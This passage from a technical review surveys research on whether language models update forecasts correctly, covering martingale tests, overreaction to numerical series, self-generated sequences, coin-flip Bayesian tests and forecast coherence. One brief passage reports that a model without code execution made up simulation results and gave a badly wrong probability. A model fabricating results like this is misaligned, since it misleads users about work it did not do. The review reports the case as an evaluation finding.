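The simplest comparison is with people. If a crowd raises a probability from 55% to 70% after a credible report and the model goes from 55% to 60%, the model moved in the same direction but only a third as far. This comparison works on questions that haven't been resolved yet, but it assumes the crowd's revision is correct.

Economists more often use outcomes. Let p₀ be the forecast before the evidence, p₁ the forecast after it, and y the outcome. They fit the line

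y − p₁ = a + b(p₁ − p₀) + error.

If revisions are the right size, they carry no information about the remaining errors, and b is zero. If b is positive, outcomes tend to lie further in the direction of the revision, which means the forecaster underreacted, while a negative b means it overreacted.

In the earlier drug example, a forecast of 50% should rise to 66.7% after a favourable trial and fall to 25% after an unfavourable one. The table shows three forecasters who move different fractions of the correct distance.

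| Distance moved | Forecast after good result | Average error | Forecast after bad result | Average error | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of the correct distance | 0.60 | +0.067 | 0.35 | −0.100 | +0.67 |
| The correct distance | 0.667 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 150% of the correct distance | 0.75 | −0.083 | 0.125 | +0.125 | −0.33 |

The same regression works for numerical forecasts, with y as the later value of a data series. It requires outcomes, so it cannot test forecasts of events that have not yet resolved.

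### Movement and uncertainty

The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin found a rule for checking a forecaster's updates without using outcomes or a human standard. A belief's movement is the sum of its squared changes, and its uncertainty is p(1 − p), where p is the forecast probability. Uncertainty is 0.25 at 50% and zero at certainty. If a forecaster updates correctly, expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty.

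The rule follows from the martingale property. Let p be the present belief and q the next one, so that the expected value of q is p. Then

expected movement: E[(q − p)²] = E[q²] − p²

expected fall in uncertainty: p(1 − p) − E[q(1 − q)] = E[q²] − p².

The two are equal at every step, and therefore over any number of steps.

Suppose a forecaster's belief goes 0.5, 0.8, 0.5, 0.8, 1. The squared changes are 0.09, 0.09, 0.09 and 0.04, so the movement is 0.31. The uncertainty fell from 0.25 to zero, so the belief moved 0.06 more than the rule allows on average. A perfect forecaster can follow the same path, so the excess alone doesn't show overreaction. For example, every step obeys the martingale property if evidence always moves a belief of 0.5 to 0.8 or 0.2 with equal chances. From 0.8, the belief then has a 60% chance of rising to 1 and a 40% chance of returning to 0.5, and the moves from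 0.2 mirror these.

| Returns to 50% | Share of questions | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 0.13 |
| One | 24% | 0.31 |
| Two | 9.6% | 0.49 |
| Three or more | 6.4% | 0.67 or more |

The average movement is exactly 0.25, but no question has that value. The forecaster seems to overreact on 40% of questions and underreact on the rest, so only an average over many questions can be evidence of a fault.

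When a belief moves from p to q, the movement exceeds the lost uncertainty by (1 − 2p)(q − p). This excess is positive when the belief moves towards 50% and negative when it moves away. In the path above, the fall from 0.8 to 0.5 adds 0.18 and the final rise to 1 subtracts 0.12. If updates average zero, the mean excess equals −2 times the martingale score times the variance of the prior beliefs. The two tests therefore measure almost the same thing, so agreement between them is not independent confirmation.

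Noise in the measured beliefs affects both. If each reading has an independent error with variance σ², the noise adds 2σ² to the movement at every step and makes a sound forecaster seem to overreact. Akke and colleagues estimate the added movement from successive changes. An error that raises one reading makes the belief appear to rise and then fall, so noise pushes successive changes in opposite directions. Correcting for noise reduced the excess movement of their simulated perfect updater from 0.024 to −0.001. Real overreaction also causes reversals, so the corrected figure tends to understate it.

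### Small models and single headlines

Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2026), in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, built EvolveCast, a test that compares language models with human forecasters. They took yes-or-no questions from Metaculus with at least 100 forecasts each. They treated a new comment on a question as a sign that something had happened, searched for articles from the week before it, and kept the title and headline of the article most similar to the comment. This gave 1,613 question-news pairs from 203 questions.

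The models had between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters. Three were small versions of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, and the others were the ordinary models they were built on. Each model answered once with the question's opening date in the prompt and once with the article's date and headline. The researchers then compared the change in the model's answer with the change in the crowd's forecast.

Each change was classified as up, down or still. The three reasoning models agreed with the crowd on 25%, 35% and 34% of pairs, while random guessing among the three labels would agree on a third. The models' changes typically differed in size from the crowd's by about 15 or 16 points, and on average the models were further from the crowd after the news than before. Giving the models all the news since the question opened did not help, and the two larger reasoning models did slightly worse with it.

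Yuan, Ding and Vlachos conclude that the models' updates were often inconsistent and tended to be too small. The evidence for inconsistency is stronger. The models often raised their forecasts when the crowd lowered its forecast, or the reverse, and they seldom left their forecasts unchanged when the crowd did. They also gave their confidence on a scale from 1 to 10, so they could not express a change of three percentage points.

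When the researchers asked the models only whether the news should move the forecast up, down or not at all, the 8-billion-parameter model agreed with the crowd almost 49% of the time. The researchers infer that the headlines contained usable evidence but the models could not turn it into numerical forecasts. This is plausible, but the two larger models strongly favoured "still" (no change) here, which would raise agreement wherever the crowd had barely moved.

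### The crowd as a standard

A forecaster who says 100% when the evidence justifies 60% has made a mistake, even if the event happens. Comparing the forecast with the outcome would reward that mistake, which is a good reason to compare forecasts with the crowd's instead. Metaculus forecasts also have a good track record, and they show what people thought at the time.

However, the crowd's revision reflects everything its members learned after the question opened, while the model saw only one headline. A small update may be the right response to that headline. The condition with accumulated news reduces this problem but still leaves out the full articles and whatever else the forecasters read. Crowds can also be slow because some members do not return to update their forecasts, and a model that matched a slow crowd would underreact too.

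The same evidence should change two forecasters' probabilities by the same amount only if they start from the same probability. A crowd that moves from 55% to 70% has multiplied its odds by 1.9. A model that starts at 90% and gives the news the same weight should move to 94.5%. Its forecast would rise by only 4.5 points, compared with the crowd's 15, so it would appear to underreact.

The researchers also rescaled the crowd's forecasts before comparing them with the model's. Their formula leaves 50% unchanged but turns 100% into 73%. A rise from 60% to 80% counts as about 10 points, and a rise from 10% to 20% counts as about 12 points. A model that copied the crowd exactly would therefore not get a perfect score.

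In EvolveCast, adding the crowd's forecast to the prompt brought no measurable improvement. But on ForecastBench, GPT-4.5's forecasts followed the market prices in its prompt almost perfectly, so the EvolveCast results may not hold for larger models.

### Overreaction to a series of numbers

The best-controlled evidence of overreaction comes from artificial data. *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) repeats an experiment that other economists had run on people. Each number in a series equals ρ times the previous one plus a random shock with a standard deviation of 20. If ρ is 0, past numbers are useless and the right forecast is always zero, while if ρ is 1, it is the latest number.

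Qwen3-32B saw 40 numbers and forecast the next two. It then saw one more number and forecast the next two again, for 40 rounds. Each number after the first therefore received two forecasts, one from two steps ahead and one from one step ahead. The revision is the difference between them. The table gives the slope b for the two extreme values of ρ.

| Condition | ρ = 0 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | −0.456 | −0.260 |
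| Prompt to act as a rational investor | −0.472 | −0.255 |
| Warning against extrapolating trends | −0.438 | −0.150 |
| After fine-tuning | −0.073 | −0.027 |

With the plain prompt and ρ at 0, a forecast that the model had just raised by 10 was on average 4.6 too high. The slopes were negative and significant for all six values of ρ and shrank towards zero as ρ rose, as they had for human subjects.

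Gao and colleagues fine-tuned the model on about 30,000 examples that paired a series with its correct forecast. They trained a small set of added parameters, typically less than 1% of the model's size, for a few hundred dollars. On new series, none of the slopes differed significantly from zero. Some overreaction may remain, because all the estimates were still negative and the 95% interval for ρ = 0 runs from about −0.17 to 0.02.

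The original slopes do not prove that the model extrapolates, because erratic forecasts produce negative slopes too. An accidental error that raises the new forecast increases the revision and lowers y − p₁ by the same amount. If a forecaster adds independent errors with standard deviation s to otherwise correct forecasts, the slope tends towards

−s² / (400ρ² + 2s²).

For ρ = 0 this is −0.5 however small the errors are, and for ρ = 1 it is −0.26 if s is about 15. Noise alone could therefore produce slopes close to those observed at both values of ρ. The researchers set the model's sampling temperature to zero, which makes its answers nearly repeatable, but its errors could still differ from one series to the next.

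Their second experiment is more convincing on this point. They gave Qwen3-32B twelve months of returns for S&P 500 companies, without names or dates, and asked for the next month's return. Each extra percentage point in the latest month raised the forecast by 0.39 points, and all eleven earlier months had positive effects too. Random errors would not line up with past returns in this way. After the model was fine-tuned on actual returns from 2001 to 2011, each extra point in the latest month lowered its forecasts for 2016 to 2024 by 0.12 points. It had learned that stocks that do well one month tend to do slightly worse the next.

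Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, showed older models the same kind of artificial series as a graph. They estimated the value of ρ implied by each model's forecasts, a measure that random errors do not bias. GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash forecast as if the series were more persistent than it was, while larger models, such as Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro, came close to the true value. Overreaction to a series therefore varies between language models.

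### Economic estimates in real time

Statistical offices publish economic statistics weeks after the period they describe, which gives researchers time to test models on live information. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had four models with web search estimate 16 American indicators every hour until the official release. The main test covers periods from November 2025 to March 2026. Overall, the best model, OpenAI's GPT-5, matched the consensus of professional economists.

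The hourly record shows when a model revised its forecast. GPT-5 put annual consumer price inflation for March 2026 at around 2.7% until early April. On 8 April its forecast jumped to about 3%, then stayed close to the figure published two days later. During the hours of the jump, a report showed an unexpectedly large drop in petrol stocks, and the Federal Reserve released meeting minutes that included warnings about inflation risks. Zhao and colleagues consider the size of the revision consistent with the effect of petrol prices on the consumer price index.

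This case is hard to interpret because March was over by 8 April, so neither event could change the prices being estimated. The events could only draw attention to what had already happened. If data on March's petrol prices were available earlier, the jump was a late correction, and GPT-5 had underreacted in the preceding days. The researchers also found their explanation after the fact, and it covers only one indicator in one month.

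A follow-up in July and August 2026 suggests the opposite for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Working as a single agent, the model gave estimates that differed from the economists' consensus by 0.97 on average, in units of each indicator's usual surprise, while the published figures differed from it by 0.62. The estimates were on the correct side of the consensus 38% of the time. When a team of agents running on the same model combined separate estimates, the average difference fell to 0.26 and the direction was correct 54% of the time. These figures measure distance from the consensus at one moment, not revisions, but they suggest that the single agent gave too much weight to its own findings.

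Prediction markets offer a rougher comparison. *TimeSeek* (Shastri, Mostafa and Lee) compared ten models with 150 markets at five points in each market's life. Some models beat the market price soon after a market opened, but all did far worse than the price just before the market closed. Slow updating would produce this pattern, but so would poor access to late news. A market price near 0% or 100% also leaves a model very little room to do better.

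### Agents that run experiments

Akke and colleagues provide the strongest evidence on recent models. They had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K2.5, Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.7 search for the best combination of ingredients or conditions in problems such as protein design. In each of ten rounds, a model chose three to ten experiments and then saw the results. A judge model, GPT-5-mini, read 13,484 of the models' reasoning traces. For each ingredient or condition, it estimated the probability that the tested model assigned to each option being in the best combination.

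After correction for noise, the beliefs moved too much at every step. The first results moved them about three times as far as later results did. The pattern was the same when the prompt replaced chemical names with generic labels, and when it removed the chemistry and described the options as things like cars and animals. Specialist knowledge of chemistry therefore cannot be the main cause of the pattern.

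The negative martingale scores mentioned earlier add little to this evidence. The probabilities of the options always sum to 1, so the two measures must have opposite signs in the uncorrected data.

A bigger worry is that the beliefs the judge reported were overconfident. Akke and colleagues could not tell whether the overconfidence came from the models or the judge. If it came from the judge, the models may appear to overreact when they don't. Suppose a model correctly believes an event is 70% likely, but the judge reports 85%. Once the outcome is known, the belief will be 100% in 70% of cases and 0% in the rest, which averages 70%. The reported belief therefore falls by 15 percentage points on average, although the model made no mistake. Correcting for random noise does not remove this kind of error.

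The researchers therefore also inferred beliefs from the experiments the models chose, without a judge, and again found overreaction. This helps, but choices are an imperfect guide to beliefs. An agent may test one option today and another tomorrow to learn about both, and its inferred belief will change even if its actual belief does not.

### Long games

In games, researchers can calculate exactly how far each observation should move a belief. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, tested Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B on repeated two-player games, a form of poker, and the hidden-identity game The Chameleon.

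In the repeated games, the opponent belongs to one of two types that differ in how often they play action A. Suppose the first type plays A 80% of the time and the second 40%. Each time the opponent plays A, the odds of the first type should double, whatever happened before. In logarithms, the correct update is

log [chance of the action under type 1 / chance of the action under type 2].

Sobotka and colleagues correlated the models' actual changes in log-odds with these correct changes. They measured beliefs both by asking the model and by training a linear probe to predict the hidden fact from the model's internal activations.

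Updates in the internal beliefs were much closer to the correct ones at first, but they got worse as the games went on. Their correlation with the correct updates had fallen below half its starting value by round 10 of the repeated games, and by the third turn in poker and The Chameleon. Llama's early updates were about the right size, but its later ones were too small. The other models' updates also shrank, so the drift is towards underreaction.

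One possible explanation, which the researchers did not test, is that the models track the share of A among past actions but not how many actions they have seen. Another observation can change the share by up to a third after two rounds, but by at most an eleventh after ten. A model that relies on the share will therefore react less and less to new observations, whereas a Bayesian gives the eleventh observation as much weight in log-odds as the third.

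In four of five tasks, the internal beliefs were also more accurate than the stated ones. The exception was guessing the secret word in The Chameleon, where the researchers had to use a cruder method to read the activations. So when a stated probability hardly moves, the model may still have picked up the evidence. But the researchers trained the probe on the right answers, so it can find information in the activations that the model doesn't use. When they pushed the activations towards a different belief about the opponent in the repeated games, play moved towards the strategy that fits that belief in only about 70% of trials.

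### Research agents

A forecaster with a search tool revises its probability as it finds evidence, even if nothing new has happened. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (Chai, Liao and colleagues, 2026) recorded these revisions in agents the researchers trained from Qwen3.6-35B. From time to time, each agent writes down a probability, the evidence so far and what to look up next. The software then deletes the raw search results, and the agent continues from its notes. The table shows the mean Brier score of the first and last recorded beliefs for two versions of the agent, named after their training methods.

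| Questions | PPO, first | PPO, last | GRPO, first | GRPO, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench (229) | 0.200 | 0.160 | 0.176 | 0.183 |
| FutureX (53) | 0.153 | 0.133 | 0.121 | 0.116 |
| Polymarket (126) | 0.177 | 0.147 | 0.187 | 0.153 |

Research improved the forecasts in five of the six comparisons. In the sixth, the agent's average confidence rose from 69.8% to 74.9% while its accuracy got slightly worse. These agents are atypical because their training rewarded revisions that a judge considered proportionate to the evidence.

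Two cases show much larger swings. Asked whether Airbnb's share price would reach $188 in a given week, one agent found a high of $189.33 and answered 98%. It then learned that only prices after the market's creation counted, and lowered its forecast to 58%, then 47%, then 45%. The price did not reach the target. In the other case, an agent gave a 4% chance that a character would say "leprechaun" in a television episode. After learning that a central character was half leprechaun, it raised its forecast to 94% and then 95%, and the word was spoken in the episode.

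Both agents ended closer to the truth, but their first answers were far too confident. Counting the final step to the outcome, the Airbnb belief moved by 0.375. Its initial uncertainty was 0.0196, which would also have been the expected movement if 98% had been justified. If so, a movement at least 19 times as large would occur no more than about 5% of the time. The limit for the other case is also about 5%. Chai and colleagues chose these cases as illustrations, so the cases do not show how often such swings happen. Both agents also looked at a market price along the way, so part of the improvement may have come from copying the market.

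### Too little from a headline, too much from a series

The studies disagree about the direction of the fault, and they cover very different models.

| Study | Models | New information | Main pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan, Ding and Vlachos | Open models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, from 2024 and 2025 | Headlines | Erratic, often too small |
| Bini and colleagues | Models from 2024 and earlier | Numerical series | Too large in the smaller models |
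| Gao and colleagues | Qwen3-32B, from 2025 | Numerical series | Too large |
| Sobotka and colleagues | Open models of 20 to 70 billion parameters, from 2024 and 2025 | Opponents' moves | Too small in later rounds |
| Zhao and colleagues | GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two Qwen3 models, from 2025 | Live news and data | No overall measure of revisions |
| Akke and colleagues | GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and three others, mostly from 2026 | Experimental results | Too large |
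| Chai and colleagues | Specially trained Qwen3.6-35B, from 2026 | Search results | Usually towards the truth |

Only the studies in the last two rows test models from 2026, and neither measures how a standard model responds to a news headline. The evidence that models underreact to news therefore comes from small models that are now old.

Qwen3 32B overreacted to numerical series in one study, but in another its updates became too small in long games, so differences between models don't fully explain the opposite results. Responding to weak and strong evidence in the same way can produce both faults. For example, a forecaster who doubles the odds after any favourable evidence always moves from 50% to 67%. This is too far if the evidence justifies multiplying the odds by only 1.2, which gives 55%, and not far enough if it justifies multiplying them by 5, which gives 83%. Akke and colleagues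 cite experiments in which people overreacted to weak evidence and underreacted to strong evidence, and others in which language models also overreacted to weak evidence. One more number in a noisy series is weak evidence, while a headline can be strong enough to nearly settle a question.

Whether a model gives new information too much or too little weight may also depend on whether it starts from that information or from its earlier belief. Suppose a model starts from the most prominent figure available and adjusts it only halfway to the right answer. In a series with ρ = 0.2, where the latest number is 50 and the correct forecast is 10, the model starts from 50 and answers 30, which gives the latest number too much weight. On a news question where its earlier belief is 50% and the headline justifies 80%, the model starts from 50% and answers 65%, which gives the news too little weight.

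An experiment could separate these explanations by giving one model the same evidence in two forms. A tester could invent a factory whose output predicts a shortage with known reliability, and report the output either as a headline or as the latest entry in a table. If the strength of the evidence explains the difference, both forms should produce the same revision, and the model should go from overreacting to underreacting as the evidence gets stronger. If the starting point explains it, the two forms should produce different revisions even when the evidence is equally strong.

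## Whether predictions stay stable when a model reads its own answers

A model's forecasts can drift predictably when evidence comes from outside, even if it updates correctly, because it may assign the wrong probabilities to that evidence. A tester can rule out this cause by having the model generate the evidence. The model samples the next item in a sequence from its own probabilities, reads it as part of the prompt, and forecasts again. After many runs, the tester checks whether the average forecast has changed.

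A Bayesian's average prediction would not change if they treated their own imagined results as real. Suppose a Bayesian who initially considers every bias of a coin equally likely sees six heads in eight flips. The chance of heads on the next flip is then (6 + 1)/(8 + 2), or 70%. The Bayesian imagines the ninth flip, with a 70% chance of heads, and treats the result as real.

| Imagined flip | Chance | Next prediction of heads | Product |
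|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 0.7 | 8/11 = 0.727 | 0.509 |
| Tails | 0.3 | 7/11 = 0.636 | 0.191 |
| Average prediction | | | 0.700 |

In a single run, the Bayesian's prediction can drift far from where it started, because a few imagined heads in a row make further heads more likely. But the imagined flips give the Bayesian no new information, so the rises and falls cancel on average. This holds even if the real coin is fair, because the calculation doesn't involve the real coin.

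### Coins, numbers and patients

Language models can pick up a pattern from examples in a prompt without retraining. This is called in-context learning, and several theories describe it as a form of Bayesian inference. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) were the first to test this idea by having models read their own output, in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* They used data whose order carries no information, such as flips of one coin. To show why this matters, they describe a company that has results for 50 of the 100 patients in a drug trial and asks a model to fill in the rest. If the model's predictions drift as it reads the results it has invented, its forecast for a patient will depend on whether it fills in that patient first or last.

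The models were Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, on some tasks, GPT-4. They continued three kinds of sequence: coin flips with a 30%, 50% or 70% chance of heads, numbers drawn from a bell curve, and short texts about patients. Half the patients had a symptom, and a disease affected 70% of those with the symptom and 30% of those without. In the main coin task, each model saw 50 flips and generated 25 or 100 more, in 200 separate runs.

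Falck and colleagues' first statistic is the average of the first half of the generated sequence minus the average of the second half. If the martingale property holds, this difference should be close to zero, because an expected prediction that doesn't drift after any possible history also doesn't drift on average over all histories. But a difference near zero is not enough to establish the property, since upward drift after some histories can cancel downward drift after others.

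| First generated flip | Chance of heads on flip 1 | On flip 2 | On flip 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Tails | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The average stays constant, but anyone who has seen the first flip can predict the direction of the next change. The second statistic can detect this by comparing the flip right after each head with a flip several places later. For a Bayesian, these two flips are equally likely to be heads. Here, the first flip contributes 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.7) = −0.05 to the statistic.

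Falck and colleagues compared both statistics with the range that would contain 95% of a simulated Bayesian's results. Most models stayed within the range when they generated 25 coin flips, though GPT-4 mostly did not. Models fell outside it more often with 100 flips. In the tests with numbers, every model in the main comparison except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both failed on the patient texts.

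A third statistic is the spread in the share of heads between runs. According to *Bayesian Predictive Inference Beyond Martingales* (2025), if the order of flips carries no information, the share of heads in infinitely long runs follows the ordinary Bayesian posterior, so the spread measures the model's uncertainty about the coin. Quadrupling the number of observed flips should roughly halve this spread. It shrank more slowly for Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 was also overconfident when given few flips.

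Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian. This is justified if it means exact Bayesian inference, which one clear violation is enough to refute. The results are less informative about how far the models depart from it, because a statistic outside the range shows that there is a drift but not how large it is. The researchers also point out that rare lapses accumulate. A model with a 1% chance per flip of lapsing into some other pattern will lapse at least once in 22% of runs of 25 flips and 63% of runs of 100. The failures on shorter sequences of numbers and patients are therefore stronger evidence than those on long sequences of coin flips.

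### Answering one question repeatedly

In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) applied the test to ordinary multiple-choice questions. They told a model to write a long list of answers to the same question, drawing each from its own probabilities. Each possible answer was a single letter, so the researchers could read its exact probability from the model's output layer at every step.

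In Llama 3.1 8B, the average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Kim and colleagues suggest that the growing list of answers gives the model information about its own uncertainty. If so, the probabilities should settle faster when the list starts with a few "seed" answers, which the researchers obtained by asking the question separately in the normal way. Five seeds removed most of the early drift.

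They also fine-tuned the models with what they call a self-consistency loss. It compares the average prediction at an early position in the list, p, with the average at a later position, q, and trains the model to reduce

−Σ q(a) log p(a), summed over the possible answers a.

Training holds the later prediction, q, fixed, so only the early prediction changes. If the model starts at 50% for an answer and settles at 70%, it learns to start at 70%. The loss also limits the remaining drift. If the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two predictions, a standard measure of their difference, is at most ε, no answer's average probability can differ by more than √(ε/2). For ε = 0.02, that is 10 percentage points.

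Fine-tuning reduced drift on all three question sets, although the training questions came from only one of them, CommonsenseQA. The table shows Llama 3.1 8B's results on 200 questions from that set. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. The Brier score here sums over all five options, so it isn't comparable with the scores for yes-or-no questions in earlier sections.

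| Method | Accuracy | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One direct answer | 78% | 0.107 | 0.345 |
| List without seeds | 50% | 0.127 | 0.643 |
| List with five seeds | 78% | 0.197 | 0.432 |
| Fine-tuned, five seeds | 77% | 0.067 | 0.330 |

The second row shows that a model's probabilities can become stable but less accurate than they were at the start. Accuracy fell by 28 points when the model wrote a list, apparently because writing it interfered with answering the question. With the seeds, accuracy returned to exactly the level of a direct answer, perhaps because the seeds were direct answers that the model only had to copy.

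Predictions that drifted less were not reliably better calibrated either. On a small general-knowledge test, the calibration error of the other main model, OLMo-3-7B, rose from 0.094 without seeds or fine-tuning to 0.299 with both. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that coherence does not guarantee calibration. The loss never uses the correct answers, so a model could satisfy it by giving every option the same probability at every step.

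The drift is harder to interpret because the prompt included instructions to choose each answer independently and ignore earlier answers. A model that followed these instructions perfectly would never change its probabilities, so the test partly measures how well a model follows an unusual instruction.

### Real coin flips

Results have been more favourable when researchers supply the data themselves. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) gave small open models sequences of coin flips and measured the probability they assigned to heads on the next flip. Before seeing any flips, every model favoured heads. Telling models without instruction tuning how biased the coin was had little effect, and they still put heads at about 60% to 80%. Actual flips helped much more. Predictions improved markedly after three flips, although some error remained after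 100.

Gupta and colleagues attribute most of the error to the models' initial bias towards heads rather than to faulty updating. The self-generated test cannot detect this bias, because a Bayesian who wrongly expects heads will still make predictions that are stable on average.

To study the updates, they switched the coin from 75% heads to 25% halfway through 100 flips. The models behaved like a Bayesian who gradually forgets. Such a reasoner keeps a running count α for heads and β for tails, predicts heads with probability α/(α + β), and multiplies both counts by a factor γ before adding each new flip. If γ is 1, this is ordinary Bayesian updating. If γ is smaller, the latest flip eventually determines a share 1 − γ of the prediction. The fitted values of γ imply these shares:

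| Model | Without instruction tuning | With instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 51% | 69% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12% | 53% |
| Mistral-7B | 31% | 9% |

For an ordinary Bayesian who started with no preference and has seen 50 flips, the share is about 2%. A prediction that depends mostly on the last flip is not close to Bayesian, although some forgetting is sensible when a coin can change. The mismatch may grow with longer sequences, since Sobotka and colleagues found that models' updates matched the Bayesian ones less and less as a game went on.

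The forgetful reasoner nevertheless has the martingale property. Write S for α + β and p for α/S. A new head gives a prediction of (γα + 1)/(γS + 1), and a new tail gives γα/(γS + 1). Weighted by p and 1 − p, they average

(γα + p)/(γS + 1) = p(γS + 1)/(γS + 1) = p.

A model can pass Falck and colleagues' first two tests without treating the flips as coming from one unchanging coin. Consider a forgetful reasoner with γ = 0.88, about the value for Llama-3.1-8B, and both counts starting at 1. After four heads followed by four tails, it gives a 39% chance of heads, and after the same flips in reverse order it gives 61%. An ordinary Bayesian would say 50% both times. The third statistic should detect this, because a forgetful reasoner does not become more certain as the sequence grows. The average over the two orders is also 50%, which fits the thesis of *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not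 in Realization* (2025) that models are Bayesian only on average over different orders of the data.

### Bayesian inference with reasoning and code

The models in these studies predicted the next item without reasoning first. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) tested whether reasoning and the ability to run code make a difference.

The first consistency checks used 30 sets of questions based on ForecastBench. Ten sets reworded a question, ten used nested events, and ten paired an event with its complement. When each question was asked in a separate chat, nearly every combination of model and check produced contradictions in more than half of the sets. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 35% chance that China would blockade or quarantine Taiwan before September 2026, and an 88% chance that it would not. It also gave an 80% chance that Russia would control at least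 75% of the Donbas at the end of October, but a 60% chance that it would control at least 70%.

When the questions came one after another in the same chat, Gemini's answers contradicted each other on only three of the 30 sets, and Gemma 4 31B's on only one. Reading its own answers made a model more coherent, as in the earlier tests that put all the questions in one prompt. This shows that the models can apply the rules, but reading earlier answers doesn't improve the first one, and a poor first answer may make the later ones worse.

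The rates for separate chats probably overstate the problem. Filbry and colleagues count every contradiction, however small, and a nested set fails if any of its six forecasts is out of order. Some of the rewordings also change the meaning. A share price can dip below $100 during the day without closing below it, and a court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down.

The main experiment used invented proteins with known statistical properties. The models received a prior, the results of some measurements, and every probability needed to apply Bayes' rule. In one case, the correct probabilities for the two leading proteins were 96.7% and 3.3%. Gemma 4 answered 64.3% and 35.7% without reasoning, but matched the correct figures exactly when it used reasoning.

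A harder version of the problem had no exact formula and needed a simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified this, but when it couldn't run code, it made up the results and gave 85% to a protein whose correct probability was 26%. When it could run code, it wrote a working simulation and answered 27%.

Recent models can therefore carry out Bayesian inference when the problem is completely specified. Forecasting problems rarely are. A forecaster has to estimate, for example, how much a cancelled meeting changes the probability of a peace agreement, and that is usually harder than the arithmetic.

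### From coins to forecasts

The tests with coins and lists do not involve predicting outside events, and two of their assumptions do not hold in forecasting. The first is that order carries no information. A later news report often replaces an earlier one, so a forecaster should give a correction more weight than the story it corrects.

The second is that a model may learn from the items it generates. A coin flip, even an imagined one, counts as data about the coin, so each run's prediction should move. But a forecaster's own answers contain no new information about an election. If it gives a candidate a 60% chance of winning and then reads ten of its own answers, its forecast should stay at 60% in every run, not just on average. Suppose that after reading its answers, it instead becomes certain of a win in 60% of runs and certain of a loss in the other 40%. The average is still 60%, so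 the forecaster passes the martingale test, even though every run became certain without new evidence. Testers should therefore also measure how much forecasts differ between runs when forecasters work from their own notes, like the research agents in the last section.

The coin test could be adapted to forecasting by letting the model generate news. In the drug example, the model would first give the chance of approval and then draw a trial result from its own probabilities. A new session would present that result as a real report and ask for the chance of approval again. Over many draws, the new answers should still average 50%. This would test how the model responds to a report, whereas the expected-evidence check tests how it answers a hypothetical question. It would work only if the model could not tell invented reports from real ones. A forecaster that greatly overestimates the drug's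 chances could still pass, as it could with the expected-evidence check.

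## Whether consistency predicts accuracy

Consistency checks don't compare forecasts with outcomes, so they are a useful proxy for accuracy only if inconsistent forecasters also tend to be inaccurate. A small part of this link is mathematically guaranteed, but the rest depends on how real models behave, and the evidence for it is mixed.

### The error that a contradiction proves

If a forecaster gives 60% to both an event and its negation, changing both forecasts to 50% lowers their total squared error from 0.52 to 0.50, whether or not the event happens.

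The pair (0.5, 0.5) is the coherent pair closest to (0.6, 0.6). Each forecast moves by 0.1, so the squared distance between the pairs is 0.02, exactly the improvement in the total error. Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, proved the general result. Let f be a list of forecasts, g the nearest coherent list and y the list of outcomes, each 0 or 1. If d² stands for the sum of squared differences between two lists, then

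d²(g, y) ≤ d²(f, y) − d²(f, g).

Moving from f to g therefore lowers the total squared error by at least d²(f, g), whatever happens.

The proof uses the fact that any possible list of outcomes is coherent, as is any mixture of coherent lists. Every point on the straight line from g to y is therefore coherent. If that line made an angle of less than 90 degrees with the line from g to f, a short step from g towards y would reach a coherent list closer to f than g is, which is impossible because g is the closest coherent list to f. The angle is therefore at least 90 degrees, and the inequality follows from Pythagoras' theorem.

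The improvement can be larger than the minimum. In another example from Predd and colleagues, a forecaster gives E a probability of 95% and F a probability of 55%, although F must happen if E does. The table compares the total squared error of these forecasts with that of two coherent alternatives.

| Outcome | 0.95 and 0.55 | 0.75 and 0.75 (nearest) | 0.60 and 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| E and F happen | 0.205 | 0.125 | 0.170 |
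| Only F happens | 1.105 | 0.625 | 0.370 |
| Neither happens | 1.205 | 1.125 | 1.170 |

Both alternatives beat the original forecasts in every row, but neither beats the other in every row. The contradiction therefore proves that better forecasts exist, but it doesn't show which forecasts are right.

Predd and colleagues extended de Finetti's result from squared error to every continuous scoring rule that rewards honest probabilities, including the logarithmic rule. They proved that under any such rule, each incoherent list of forecasts has a coherent list that beats it. Pruss (2021), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules*, showed that a condition weaker than continuity is enough. Dragonevskiy adds that partial repairs also help. If a forecaster moves to the nearest forecasts that satisfy the negation rule, its total squared error falls in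 every outcome, even if its other contradictions remain.

Making forecasts coherent can still make an individual forecast worse. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, a forecaster gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. The nearest coherent forecasts are 45% for both. If the true chances are 40% and 30%, the change makes the first forecast wrong, although the total squared distance from the truth falls from 0.04 to 0.025.

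### The error that stays hidden

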